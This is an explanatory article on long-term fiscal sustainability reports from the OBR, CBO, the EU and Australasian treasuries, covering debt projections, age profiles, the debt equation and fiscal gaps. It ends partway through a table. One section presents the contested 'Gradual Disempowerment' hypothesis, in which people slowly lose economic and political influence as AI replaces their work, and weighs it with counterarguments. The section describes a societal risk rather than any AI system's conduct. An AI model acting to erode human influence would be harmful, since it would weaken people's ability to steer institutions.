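# Long-term fiscal sustainability and fiscal risk reports, and how a gradual loss of human influence could be reported in the same way

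## What long-term fiscal reports are and what problem they address

In July 2026 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's independent fiscal forecaster, projected that British government debt would rise from about 95% of national income in 2030-31 to about 300% by 2075-76 if policy did not change. The projection appears in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), which is an example of a long-term fiscal report. These official reports project a country's public finances several decades ahead to see whether the government could keep its present promises without its debt growing out of control. Finance ministries and independent budget offices publish them every few years, and in several countries the law requires them to.

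Long-term fiscal reports deal with slow-building risks, which are harms that accumulate over years or decades without a single event that forces a response. Population ageing is the standard example. The OBR projects that the median age in the UK will rise from 40 in 2025 to 49 in 2075, with little change from one year to the next.

### The basic vocabulary

Almost every figure in these reports is a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. The debt ratio is government debt as a percentage of GDP. Analysts prefer it to an amount in pounds or dollars because a larger economy generates more tax revenue and can carry a larger debt.

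Each year's borrowing has two parts. The first is the gap between what the government collects and what it spends on pensions, hospitals, schools, defence and everything else except interest. Revenue minus this spending is the primary balance, which is called a primary deficit when it is negative. The second part is the interest on debt from earlier years. The two parts can move in opposite directions. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan budget analyst of the US Congress, projects that the US primary deficit will shrink from 2.6% of GDP in 2026 to 2.1% in 2036 (CBO, 2026). It projects that the total deficit will still grow, from 5.8% to 6.7%, because interest costs will rise by more than the primary deficit falls.

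The OBR's main figures for the UK, as percentages of GDP, run as follows.

| Financial year | Debt | Primary balance | Net interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025-26 | 94 | −1.4 | 2.9 |
| 2030-31 | 95 | +1.5 | 3.1 |
| 2035-36 | 98 | −0.4 | 3.8 |
| 2045-46 | 117 | −1.2 | 5.0 |
| 2055-56 | 154 | −3.0 | 6.5 |
| 2065-66 | 215 | −5.1 | 8.7 |
| 2075-76 | 300 | −7.3 | 12.2 |

Tax and other revenue, excluding interest receipts, stays around 41% of GDP over this period. Non-interest spending grows from 40% to 49%, mainly because health care rises from 8% of GDP in 2030-31 to 13% in 2075-76 and the state pension from 5% to about 9%. The government borrows the difference, then borrows more to pay the interest. By the last row, interest exceeds the primary deficit. The OBR calls a fiscal position unsustainable when interest on the debt is on course to absorb an ever-growing share of national income, as it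 is in these figures.

Debt projections depend heavily on interest rates. In September 2026, after a sharp rise in the US government's borrowing rates, Senator Jeff Merkley asked the CBO for updated figures. Ma (2026) reported in *Here's how much worse U.S. debt could get as Treasury yields surge* that with rates one percentage point above the CBO's assumptions, US debt would reach 222% of GDP by 2056, 47 points more than in the CBO's main projection. The primary deficit in that year would be only 0.4 points larger, and nearly all the rest of the increase would come from interest, including interest on the added interest.

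The main projection in such a report is the baseline, which shows what would happen if current policy did not change. In the CBO's baseline, laws on taxes and spending generally stay as they are. Unlike a forecast, which describes what analysts expect to happen, a projection describes what would follow from stated assumptions, which the analysts may be quite sure will fail.

The OBR's report contains both a forecast, which ends in 2030-31, and a projection for later years, which adds each year's borrowing to the stock of debt. The projected debt ratio reaches 300%, but the OBR does not expect that to happen. It thinks no country could stay on such a path, and that it is "almost certain" some future government would raise taxes or cut spending first. The 300% figure shows how large those changes would have to be. Because governments may act on the projection, it is hard to check afterwards.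 If debt stands at 120% of GDP in 2076, that alone will not show whether the analysts got the economy wrong or a chancellor acted on the warning.

### Who publishes them, and how far ahead they look

The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) has the longest horizon, but it deals only with Social Security, the US public scheme for old-age, survivors' and disability benefits. It covers the 75 years from 2026 to 2100 because that is long enough to include the remaining lifetime of virtually everyone now in the scheme. The OBR projects all of the UK's public finances over fifty years. The CBO's baseline runs for ten years, and the CBO then publishes extensions of it for further decades. In the current thirty-year extension, US debt reaches 175% of GDP in 2056, according to *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook* by the Committee for a Responsible Federal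 Budget, a Washington budget watchdog.

The European Union publishes its Ageing Report every three years. The latest edition, from April 2024, covers 2022 to 2070, according to Moshammer and Schroth (2024) in the European Central Bank's *Economic Bulletin*. The report is narrower than its British and American counterparts. It covers spending on pensions, health care, long-term care and education, according to the Council of the EU (2024), which endorsed it. The European Commission and the European Central Bank use the results in their own analyses of whether member states can sustain their debts.

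In Australia and New Zealand, the treasuries write the long-term fiscal reports, which cover the next forty years. The Australian Treasury's *2023 Intergenerational Report* (2023) was the sixth and runs to 2062–63. The Charter of Budget Honesty Act 1998 requires one every five years, and the first came out in 2002, as the Australian Public Service Commission's *Intergenerational Report 2023* notes. New Zealand's Public Finance Act requires the Treasury to produce a Long-term Fiscal Statement. The New Zealand Treasury's *Budget Economic and Fiscal Update 2025* (2025) lists it among the documents due every three or four years.

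The British series has changed form more than once. The government set up the OBR in 2010, and a 2011 act made examining and reporting on the sustainability of the public finances its main duty. From 2011 the OBR published *Fiscal sustainability reports*, which contained long-term projections and tests of how much the results changed under different assumptions. These reports dealt with slow trends and were poorly suited to sudden shocks such as a financial crisis. So between 2017 and 2021 the OBR also published a separate *Fiscal risks report* every two years. In January 2022 Parliament amended the OBR's remit to give it more freedom over the contents, and since that July a single annual *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (FRS) has covered both kinds of analysis. The long-term projections still appear every two years. The 2026 edition is the first since 2018 devoted entirely to them,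 and the Treasury has to respond to it, as it did to the 2025 edition in November 2025.

There is good reason to cover trends and shocks in the same report. In one of the OBR's 2026 scenarios, the government fails to deliver its planned improvement in the primary balance by 2030-31, and a major shock then hits the economy about every nine years, as in the recent past. Debt reaches about 540% of GDP in 2075-76 instead of 300%.

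### Why governments put such risks off

In the OBR's baseline, debt starts to rise in 2032-33, passes 100% of GDP only in the late 2030s, and is clearly on an unsustainable path by the late 2040s. A British parliament lasts at most five years, so a chancellor who raises taxes today to prevent the debt of the 2050s loses votes at the next election, while the benefit goes to much later governments. Opposition parties have no more reason to focus on the distant future. When the Australian report of 2023 came out, the shadow treasurer, Angus Taylor, said that Australians were worried about their lives "in 40 days not in 40 years" (Liberal Party of Australia, 2023). This was a partisan attack, so it is weak evidence of what voters thought, but it does show which argument a politician expected to win with.

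Reform would also leave some people worse off, and they know who they are. Under the triple lock, the UK raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%. The OBR estimates that if the pension rose with average earnings instead, it would cost about 7% of GDP in 2075-76 rather than 9%, and debt would be about 260% of GDP. Pensioners and workers who expect to become pensioners would lose from this change, and they vote. The gains would go to taxpayers in the 2060s and 2070s, many of whom are not yet born.

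New Zealand's governing National Party plans to spare such voters by keeping the pension age at 65 until 2044, after which it might rise gradually to 67, according to the New Zealand Initiative's *Treasury warning never grows old*. The New Zealand Initiative is a think tank that argues for reform, and its complaint that politicians met the latest Treasury warning with silence is an opinion. The Treasury's chief executive, Iain Rennie, has himself spoken of two decades of consistent warnings about ageing, in remarks that Inside Government printed.

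Another problem is that there is usually no known deadline. Phillip Swagel, the CBO's director, told a panel in October 2026 that members of Congress ask when they need to act and that he "can't say for sure what is the deadline". *Over the next decade, the U.S. Treasury will spend $20 trillion* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as calling this "both a blessing and a curse". The OBR similarly thinks a fiscal crisis would come at some point if debt kept rising, but does not claim to know where the tipping point is. Social Security is a partial exception. Its trustees project that its reserves will run out in 2034, after which it could not pay all scheduled benefits under current law. But although costs have exceeded income every year since 2021, the reserves have covered the difference, so the date has not yet forced any action.

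Without a deadline, people can easily hope that growth will solve the problem. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has said that 3% growth would be enough for the country to grow out of its debt. Swagel thinks growth would have to be 5% to 6%, and that it is "probably not plausible" that a strong economy could solve the problem alone. Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*, reports that Swagel concludes the remaining options are taxes and spending, which are "inherently political choices".

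If British productivity grew as it did in the three decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and governments let public spending shrink as a share of the economy, the OBR's projection for debt in 2075-76 would fall from 300% of GDP to about 180%. If governments instead kept spending's share constant, as they broadly have over the past fifty years, most of that improvement would vanish. The OBR adds that growth from AI might bring in less tax than other growth, because it could shift national income from pay to profits, which are taxed less.

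The longer a government waits to correct its finances, the larger the correction has to be. The OBR measures this with the fiscal gap, which is the change in the primary balance that would bring the debt ratio to a chosen level by a chosen year. To have debt at 95% of GDP in 2075-76, the UK would need a permanent improvement of 3.8% of GDP from 2031-32, roughly what the main tax on company profits raises. If governments did nothing until 2052-53, the improvement would have to be about 8% of GDP, close to the entire health budget. Debt would reach the same level either way, but in the second case younger generations would pay nearly all of the cost. The Social Security Trustees similarly say that waiting until their scheme's reserves are gone would concentrate larger changes on fewer years and fewer generations.

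One can still argue for waiting, since the projections might prove too gloomy and a tax rise would then have been unnecessary. The OBR answers that uncertainty is no reason to ignore the problem, because acting early costs much less. That is persuasive as far as the arithmetic goes, but no projection can settle how much the voters of 2026 should give up for those of 2076.

### Gradual disempowerment, a risk of the same shape

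Other harms might build in the same way as public debt. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, with no sudden takeover and no AI system plotting one. Influence here means people's real ability to steer these systems, as distinct from formal authority over them. They argue that the systems serve people tolerably well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend, and states rely largely on taxes on their citizens' work. If AI came to do most of that work more cheaply, the systems would no longer need people in this way, and votes and purchases would lose much of their force. A state that drew its revenue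 mainly from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Losses in one system would spread to the others, since companies that profit from replacing people could spend the money on shaping policy and opinion. In the extreme case, people could no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and Kulveit and colleagues think that this could be permanent.

A gradual loss of human influence resembles public debt in its incentives and timing. A firm that hands decisions to AI gains at once, and a firm that keeps people in charge risks immediately losing business to it. The harm from handing over decisions comes later and falls on everyone. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that in the meantime the economy might thrive by the usual measures, and people might even grow richer while making a smaller share of economic decisions. Nobody could say when it would be too late to act.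 Delay might also do more harm than it does with debt, because people would need the influence they were losing in order to win it back.

This is a contested hypothesis. Kulveit and colleagues concede that it "might sound implausible", given that new technology has usually left people better off, and they argue from mechanisms without measuring any influence already lost. Several things could prevent the loss. Human work might stay necessary in enough places to preserve people's leverage, or voters might see what was happening and get laws passed in time. People might also live well from capital or public transfers and keep control of the institutions that paid them. The OBR can begin its projections from a debt ratio that hardly anyone disputes, but there is no agreed starting figure for human influence.

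## How a fifty-year projection is made

The OBR starts with an undisputed debt ratio. To project the rise from 95% of GDP in 2030-31 to 300% in 2075-76, its analysts estimate how many people of each age will live in the UK, what the state will spend on them and collect from them, how fast the economy will grow, and what interest the government will pay. Then they add up the borrowing year by year. Most of this is arithmetic, and anyone with a spreadsheet can roughly reproduce the main results. Choosing the assumptions is harder, and a few of them largely determine the outcome.

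### The five-year forecast

The first five years of the projection come from the OBR's ordinary forecast of March 2026, which covers taxes and spending in detail, based on policies the government has announced. In that forecast, the primary balance moves from a deficit of 1.4% of GDP in 2025-26 to a surplus of 1.5% in 2030-31. That would be the largest British primary surplus since 2000-01.

The last year, 2030-31, matters most because the analysts carry it forward. From 2031-32 they assume that the economy runs at its normal capacity, without booms or recessions, and that policy stays as it was the year before. Each tax and each kind of spending then keeps roughly its share of GDP unless there is a specific reason for it to change, such as ageing or a government commitment with a set date. A surplus that is so far only planned therefore affects the projection for all forty-five later years.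 If the government instead ended the decade with a deficit as large as in 2025-26, debt would be on an unsustainable path almost from the start of the 2030s.

Spending held at a constant share of GDP grows as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by 1.5% a year after inflation, so does spending on the police or the railways. The OBR treats this as the natural meaning of unchanged policy, because people who grow richer tend to expect public services to keep pace.

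### The population

The population figures come from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), which published its latest projection in April 2026. The ONS starts with the number of people at each age. For each later year, it adds a year to everyone's age, subtracts deaths using the death rate for each age, and adds births and net migration.

The population projection rests on three assumptions. Women have about 1.4 children each, as they do now. Life expectancy rises from about 81½ years to 86½ by 2075. Each year, 230,000 more people arrive than leave, starting in 2031. Over fifty years, these assumptions give more than 30 million births, more than 40 million deaths and nearly 12 million net arrivals. The population peaks at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s and then falls to about 71½ million.

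The population's age mix affects the public finances more than its size does. There are now about 30 people above the state pension age for every 100 adults below it, a ratio that has hardly moved since the 1970s. By 2075 there would be more than 40, even though the OBR assumes the pension age will rise to 68 in the late 2030s and 69 in the 2070s. The projected number of pensioners is fairly dependable, because everyone who will be over 69 in 2075 is already alive. Births and migration are much harder to predict, and migration has swung with government policy.

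A higher birth rate would not solve the debt problem within fifty years. The OBR modelled a scenario with more births and fewer deaths, which made the population about 9 million larger by 2075. Debt reached about 340% of GDP, about 40 percentage points higher than in the baseline, because children need schooling for many years before they pay much tax, and fewer deaths mean more pensioners.

### Age profiles

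An age profile shows how much the state spends on, or collects from, an average person at each age. The OBR has one for each main public service and for each tax that clearly varies with age. For example, it takes the health figures from NHS England data for 2022-23 and the income tax figures from a survey of personal incomes in the same year. It then expresses all the figures in 2030-31 terms. The averages include people who use no services and people who pay no tax.

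Education accounts for nearly half of what the state spends on people aged 10 to 19. Health spending per person is fairly flat until the mid-fifties and then climbs steeply. Spending on social care, help with daily living for people who are frail or disabled, rises sharply after 80. The state pension makes up about 40% of state spending on people over 70. Income tax payments peak at around age 45, when most people are in work and earnings are high. National Insurance contributions, a second tax on earnings, fall almost to zero at the pension age.

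An average person costs the state more than they pay until about 21, pays more than they cost until about 67, and then costs more again. The running total returns to zero at about 82, which is also the average life expectancy in 2030-31. A typical life is therefore close to neutral for the public finances. This is partly because the profiles leave out interest on debt and describe a year in which taxes and spending roughly balance.

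To project spending on a service, the analysts multiply the average cost at each age by the number of people of that age and add up the results. Suppose a service costs £1,000 a year for each person under 65 and £5,000 for each older person. A village with 80 younger and 20 older people spends £180,000. If it later has 70 younger and 30 older people, it spends £220,000, or 22% more, for the same quality of service. The OBR does this calculation for the whole country for each year, and generally assumes that the cost at each age rises in line with average earnings.

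On this method, education spending falls from 4.3% of GDP in 2030-31 to 3.4% in 2075-76, because there are fewer children. Adult social care spending rises from 1.2% to 1.8%. Tax revenue changes much less, because most of it comes from people of working age, whose share of the population changes less than the shares of the young and the old. Income tax and National Insurance together stay at about 18½% of GDP.

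An age profile describes only one moment, so it may not hold for fifty years. A 75-year-old in 2075 may be healthier than a 75-year-old today, so the OBR shifts its health profile towards older ages by one year every twenty years, assuming that people will spend half of their extra years of life in good health. In recent British data, however, life expectancy has been flat and healthy life expectancy has fallen. Schools may also cost more than the projection implies, because a class that loses three pupils still needs a teacher. Older workers may lose some of their pay advantage when many more of them compete for senior jobs. The analysts also assume that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for their work, will stay at its present level, but AI could change it.

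### Economic growth

To project the size of the workforce, the OBR combines the same population figures with the share of each age group that it expects to have a job or be looking for one. It expects people to retire later, so the share among those aged 65 to 69 rises from under 30% in 2025 to nearly 45% by the mid-2040s. Later retirement roughly offsets the effect of ageing for thirty years, after which the growing number of people over 75 lowers the overall rate. Averaged over the whole period, the workforce hardly grows.

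Nearly all economic growth therefore has to come from productivity, which is output per hour of work. The OBR calculates output with a standard formula from growth theory:

Y = A × K<sub>M</sub><sup>α</sup> × K<sub>G</sub><sup>β</sup> × L<sup>1−α−β</sup>

Y is the economy's potential output, L is hours worked, K<sub>M</sub> is the private sector's stock of buildings, machines, software and other capital, and K<sub>G</sub> is the government's. The exponents are two-thirds for labour, one-tenth for government capital and the remaining 0.23 or so for private capital. A 1% increase in hours therefore raises output by about two-thirds of 1%, and doubling all three inputs doubles output. A is total factor productivity, which measures how efficiently the economy combines labour and capital and depends on technology, skills and organisation.

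Analysts can use the formula to calculate how much firms would invest as technology improves, but it doesn't explain A. The OBR assumes that A will grow by 0.8% a year at first and by 1% from the 2040s. With the added capital, productivity growth rises from 1.0% to 1.5% a year and averages 1.4% over the projection. British productivity grew by about 2.3% a year between 1975 and 2007 and by only 0.4% between 2009 and 2025, so the OBR is judging that growth will recover from the slowdown but not return to its earlier rate. If A grew by only 0.2% a year, as it has since 2009, debt would rise almost two and a half times as fast as in the baseline, unless governments trimmed their spending to match.

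With productivity growing at 1.4% a year and a workforce that stays the same size, GDP grows by about 1.5% a year after inflation. Prices across the economy rise by 2.2% a year, so nominal GDP, the cash value of output, grows by 3.7% a year, the rate that matters for debt.

### Why health care gets its own treatment

Health spending is the largest item in the projection, and one of the few that the OBR expects to outgrow the economy even without ageing. The OBR projects that it will grow by about 2.5% a year after inflation, from three sources. Changes in the number of people, their ages and their health add 0.4 percentage points. Rising incomes add 1.2 points, because richer countries choose to spend more on health. When GDP grows by 1%, this effect raises health spending by 0.8%. The remaining 1 point comes from what the OBR calls other cost pressures.

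The last of these comes mostly from the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When factories produce more per worker, they can raise wages. A nurse cannot easily look after twice as many patients, but hospitals have to raise nurses' pay anyway or they will leave for other jobs. The cost of care therefore rises faster than the cost of most other things. The price of new treatments and a slow increase in chronic illness add a little more.

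One percentage point a year compounds to about 56% over forty-five years. Without this extra growth, health spending would reach about 9% of GDP in 2075-76 instead of 13%, and total spending would rise less than half as much. This assumption adds more than ageing does to projected spending on health, the largest budget, although public debate is usually about ageing. It has a decent basis because health spending in many rich countries has grown this way for decades, but it is uncertain whether that will continue for another half-century. The OBR notes that AI might make health care much more productive, or that governments might hold costs down for decades.

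### What the projection shows

The main results, as percentages of GDP, are as follows. Small differences in the totals come from rounding.

| | 2030-31 | 2055-56 | 2075-76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 8.4 | 11.2 | 13.5 |
| State pension | 5.0 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Other welfare benefits | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Education | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Adult social care | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Public service pensions | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
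| Defence | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Public investment for net zero | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everything else except interest | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| **Total spending except interest** | **39.8** | **44.1** | **48.6** |
| **Revenue except interest receipts** | **41.3** | **41.1** | **41.3** |
| **Primary balance** | **+1.5** | **−3.0** | **−7.3** |

The triple lock accounts for about 1.2 points of the 3.6-point rise in state pension spending, and ageing for most of the rest. Defence adds 0.8 points because the government has promised to spend 3.5% of GDP on it by 2035, so the baseline includes political commitments as well as demographic trends.

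Revenue looks flat because several changes cancel out. Drivers are moving to electric cars, so fuel duty disappears, and a new charge on electric cars replaces only about a quarter of the lost revenue. Altogether, taxes affected by the move to net zero emissions fall from 1.6% of GDP to 0.5%. Tobacco duty falls to almost nothing, partly because of a ban on sales to anyone born from 2009 onwards. But inheritance and capital gains taxes rise from 1.4% of GDP to 2.2% as deaths increase among people with property to leave. Revenue from VAT, the main tax on consumption, also grows slightly.

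The primary surplus becomes a deficit by 2034-35. Total borrowing rises from 1.6% of GDP in 2030-31 to nearly 20% in 2075-76, and more than half of that increase is interest.

### The debt equation

At the end of a year, a government owes what it owed at the start, plus interest, minus any primary surplus. Dividing by GDP, which has also grown during the year, gives the equation that links these deficits to the debt ratio:

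debt ratio this year = debt ratio last year × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + nominal growth) − primary balance

This slightly simplifies the accounts. It ignores student loans, for instance. The state borrows to make these loans, which adds to its debt, but it doesn't record all of that borrowing as a deficit.

Over the OBR's projection, the interest rate averages 4.3% and nominal growth 3.7%. With debt at 95% of GDP and a primary balance of zero, the next year's ratio is 95 × 1.043 / 1.037, or about 95.55%. A primary surplus of about 0.55% of GDP would therefore hold the ratio steady. Debt in the baseline starts rising in 2032-33, two years before the primary balance goes into deficit, because the remaining surplus is by then too small to offset this increase.

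The gap between the interest rate and the growth rate can also help a government. If the two figures were swapped, with growth at 4.3% and interest at 3.7%, Britain could run a primary deficit of about 0.55% of GDP every year without its debt ratio rising. Growth has exceeded the interest rate for long periods. It was more than 10 percentage points higher in the mid-1970s, although in the early 1930s the interest rate was up to 10 points above growth. Outside the world wars, the interest rate has averaged between zero and half a point above growth. The OBR expects it to stay about half a point above, based on the yields investors demanded on long-term British government bonds in early 2026.

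A gap this small adds only a limited amount of debt by itself. If the primary balance were zero every year, these average rates would take debt from 95% to only about 123% of GDP by 2075-76. The primary deficits add much more. Interpolating linearly between the OBR's published primary balances and applying the equation year by year gives debt of about 265%. The official projection reaches 300%, probably in large part because its interest rate starts above the average, at about 5.5%, and only later falls to about 4%, so the extra early interest compounds for decades.

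High debt is also harder to stabilise. To hold debt at 300% of GDP, the government would need a primary surplus of about 1.7% of GDP, three times as large as at 95%, and it would have to start from a deficit of 7.3%. Both the 300% figure and the required surplus are optimistic, because the baseline interest rate doesn't depend on how much the government owes, and lenders would probably charge more as debt rose. The OBR used a model of how households of different ages save and work to estimate that debt on the baseline path would push interest rates up by about 2.2 percentage points by 2075-76.

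### The fiscal gap and the cost of waiting

The fiscal gap, the permanent correction that would meet a debt target, follows from the same equation. Suppose the government improves the primary balance by 1% of GDP in 2031-32 and keeps the improvement for good. After one year, debt is 1 point lower than it would have been. After two, it is slightly more than 2 points lower, because the government has saved another 1% and also some interest. If q stands for 1.043 / 1.037, then after n years the debt ratio is lower by

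(q<sup>n</sup> − 1) / (q − 1)

Under the formula, saving 1% of GDP in each of the 45 years from 2031-32 to 2075-76 lowers final debt by about 51 percentage points of GDP. Debt ends at 300% of GDP in the baseline, so bringing it down to 95% means removing 205 points. Dividing 205 by 51 gives a fiscal gap of 4.0% of GDP. The OBR's full model gives 3.8%.

If the government does nothing until 2052-53, only 24 yearly savings remain, so saving 1% of GDP a year removes about 26 points instead of 51. The necessary improvement therefore doubles, to about 8% of GDP. A government could also act gradually, with an equal step every ten years from 2031-32. Savings from the first step would accumulate for 45 years, and those from the last for only 5. The table compares a simplified calculation, which uses constant interest and growth rates, with the official figures.

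| When the government acts | Debt removed by 2075-76 for each 1% of GDP | Improvement needed, simplified | Improvement needed, OBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once in 2031-32 | 51 points | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| In five equal steps from 2031-32 | 27 points on average | 7.5% by the last decade | 7.3% by the last decade |
| All at once in 2052-53 | 26 points | 8.0% | about 8% |

Waiting nearly doubles the required yearly adjustment mainly because it leaves fewer years to reach the same target by the same date. Compound interest plays a small part. If the interest rate equalled the growth rate, saving 1% of GDP a year would reduce debt by exactly 45 points of GDP over 45 years and 24 points over 24 years, so the required adjustment would still nearly double.

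Both the target and the date are choices. No British government since 2008 has aimed at a specific level of debt, and the OBR acknowledges that economists do not agree on the best one, so it also calculates the gap for debt of 40% of GDP, roughly the level before the 2008 financial crisis. That gap is 4.9%, only 1.1 points more than for the 95% target, because the extra 55 points of debt reduction can build up over 45 years. The starting point makes a bigger difference. If the primary balance in 2030-31 were no better than in 2025-26, the gap for the 95% target would be 7.3% instead of 3.8%.

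The "half the cost" comparison counts only the years up to 2075-76, which makes early action look slightly better than it is. The baseline primary deficit in that final year is 7.3%, so after an immediate improvement of 3.8% the government would still have a primary deficit of about 3.5%. Debt would have fallen to roughly half of GDP in the 2050s, but by the final year it would be passing 95% and rising quickly. After a delayed improvement of 8%, the government would have a small primary surplus in the final year, enough to keep debt about level. Early action would therefore leave more work for governments after 2076. It is still better on most counts, because Britain would spend decades with much lower debt, smaller interest bills and more room to borrow in a crisis.

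### American and European variants

The CBO projects the American budget from similar inputs. It also expects the population to age and to grow slowly, from 349 million in 2026 to 364 million in 2056, with deaths exceeding births from 2030.

The CBO treats policy more literally than the OBR. The OBR raises income tax thresholds in line with earnings to preserve the general shape of the tax system, while the CBO follows the tax law as written. Auerbach and Gale (2026) show in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook* that, under this approach, revenue rises from 17.5% of GDP in 2026 to 18.8% in 2056 as growing incomes push people into higher tax brackets. In one large exception, the CBO assumes that Congress will find the money to pay Social Security benefits in full after the reserves run out, although current law does not provide for it.

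The two countries' debts also grow for different reasons. Britain's primary deficit widens for decades, while America's stays at about 2% of GDP for thirty years and is about as large in 2056 (2.2%) as it is now. Those American deficits add up to roughly 60 points of GDP, which is most of the rise in US debt from 101% to 175% of GDP. Interest accounts for the rest, because from 2031 the average interest rate on the debt exceeds the economy's growth rate by a widening margin.

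Auerbach and Gale calculate that keeping US debt at 99% of GDP in 2056 would take a permanent improvement of 2.33% of GDP from 2027. In today's economy that is about $707 billion a year, or 27% of income tax revenue. If Congress waited until 2032, the figure would be 2.82%. The simple counting rule also gives nearly the same figure here, since waiting five years reduces the number of yearly savings from 30 to 25, and 2.33 × 30 / 25 is 2.80.

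The European Commission publishes two fiscal gaps for each EU member state. Its S1 indicator is the permanent improvement in the primary balance that would bring debt to 60% of GDP, the reference level in the EU treaties, by a fixed future year. S1 is close to the OBR's measure but has a stricter target. The S2 indicator, which has no end date, is the permanent improvement that would stop the debt ratio from growing without limit, given the future costs of ageing.

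S2 avoids the problem of debt that meets its target in the final year and then rises above it. If Britain's primary deficit stayed at 7.3% of GDP for ever after 2075-76, the average interest and growth rates above would imply an S2 of nearly 7%, compared with a fiscal gap of 3.8%. However, more than three-quarters of the weight in that calculation falls on years after 2076, for which nobody has a reliable population projection. The calculation also works only if the interest rate is higher than the growth rate, because otherwise the sum over all future years has no finite value.

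## Judging a projection: policy assumptions, revisions and past errors

Analysts who agree on the debt equation can still get very different results, because they have to choose its inputs. One easily overlooked choice is how to define "unchanged policy", which a baseline assumes even though hardly any government has a policy for the 2060s.

### What counts as unchanged policy

People in the UK pay no income tax on earnings up to the personal allowance of £12,570, and at least 40% on earnings above the higher-rate threshold of £50,270. By default, the law raises both thresholds each year with prices, but governments have frozen them since 2021-22 and plan to keep them frozen until 2030-31. The OBR assumes that from 2031-32 the thresholds will rise with average earnings, which departs from both the legal default and recent practice.

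The OBR expects earnings to outgrow prices by 1.7 percentage points a year, which would double earnings relative to prices over the projection. If tax thresholds rose only with prices, the personal allowance would therefore fall from 29% of average earnings to 14%. Government receipts in 2075-76 would be 47% of GDP instead of 41%, and debt would be about 150% of GDP instead of 300%. The fiscal gap, measured against debt of 95% of GDP, would shrink from 3.8% of GDP to 1.1%.

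On the same assumption, a full-time worker on the minimum wage would start paying the 40% rate in the late 2060s. About two-thirds of the income distribution would be above the higher-rate threshold, compared with a quarter in the baseline. Laura Gardiner, the OBR's chief of staff, called this "quite a weird way to interpret unchanged policy" at a July hearing of the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). She also said the choice was finely judged. The estimate of extra revenue is probably also too high, because it leaves out people's reactions to higher taxes. The OBR roughly estimates that these reactions would reduce work by as much as if about 2 million people with average hours stopped working.

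The law also links most benefits other than the state pension to prices, while the OBR links them to earnings. Linking them to prices would by itself lower debt in 2075-76 to 210% of GDP and the fiscal gap to 2.2%. The OBR uses the same interest and growth rates in both scenarios, so the effects of the two scenarios can be added. Following the law literally on both points would therefore lower debt by about 240 percentage points, to roughly 60% of GDP, and leave no fiscal gap for the 95% target, at least before people react.

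The OBR has good reason to reject that reading, because benefits would then lose more than half their value relative to pay. But its own reading is a judgement about what future voters would accept, and the OBR doesn't treat every policy alike. It assumes the triple lock will last fifty years, although the government has committed to it only for this parliament.

The CBO has less choice, because American rules require it to build its baseline largely on current law, under which temporary tax cuts end on schedule. Auerbach and Gale calculate a "current policy" alternative, in which Congress acts as it usually has. They assume that the temporary parts of the 2025 tax and spending law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, become permanent. They also assume that, until 2036, the defence spending Congress sets each year grows with prices, and the other spending it sets each year grows with both prices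 and population. These changes add about 1% of GDP to the primary deficit in 2036. By 2056, debt is 211% of GDP instead of the 175% in the CBO's baseline, and the fiscal gap for keeping debt at 99% is 3.43% instead of 2.33%.

Current law can also change soon after analysts finish a projection. The CBO's February 2026 projection included tariff revenue through 2056, but the Supreme Court struck down some of President Trump's tariffs after the projection was complete. Auerbach and Gale estimate that losing half of the projected tariff revenue would add 16 percentage points of GDP to debt in 2056. The president quickly imposed other tariffs, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

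In both countries, a literal reading of the law gives the lower debt figure, because both tax systems contain increases that take effect without a vote. Politicians' past behaviour is some guide to whether they would let these increases happen. Congress has often extended temporary tax cuts, which makes 211% the more realistic American figure. The British evidence is less clear. Governments have frozen thresholds for years, which is harsher than the law requires, but earnings have grown at about the same rate as prices since around 2010, so nobody knows how voters would react if pay rose far above the thresholds over half a century.

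### Why faster growth may not help much

Productivity is among the most uncertain assumptions in the projection. The OBR takes its two alternative scenarios from recent British history. In the higher one, total factor productivity grows by 1.3% a year, as it did in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and GDP in 2075-76 is almost 17% larger than in the baseline. In the lower one, it grows by 0.2% a year, as it has since 2009. GDP is about 35% smaller than in the baseline, and the primary deficit reaches 23% of GDP instead of 7.3%.

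In the higher scenario, GDP per person would grow almost as much over the lifetime of someone born in 1991 as it did for someone born in 1961. In the lower scenario, it would grow no more than it did for someone born in 1901.

Faster growth raises tax revenue, but it stays at about 41% of GDP because the economy is larger too. Much of public spending also grows with the economy, because pensions, benefits and the pay of nurses and teachers follow average earnings, which rise with productivity. Debt falls to 180% of GDP in the higher scenario mainly because the OBR assumes that governments spend no more on most other things, after inflation, than in the baseline. As a result, total spending except interest is about 5% of GDP lower by 2075-76.

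Most of that improvement disappears if spending keeps pace with the economy, as it broadly has since the war, staying between roughly 35% and 45% of GDP outside major shocks. The small remaining gain comes from faster growth relative to the interest rate, because the OBR assumes that faster growth would not push the interest rate up.

David Miles, an economist on the three-member committee that leads the OBR, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that productivity would have to grow by about 2.2% a year, compared with 1.4% in the baseline, to keep debt near its present level. Even then, he added, "we would have to not spend it all". Britain's productivity growth matched the 2.2% rate for most of the six decades before 2008 but has been far lower since.

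The lower scenario may be too pessimistic for a similar reason, since the OBR assumes that governments barely cut their plans even when the country is much poorer. The table shows how the debt ratio and the fiscal gap vary across the OBR's scenarios.

| Scenario | Debt in 2075-76, % of GDP | Fiscal gap for 95% debt, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|
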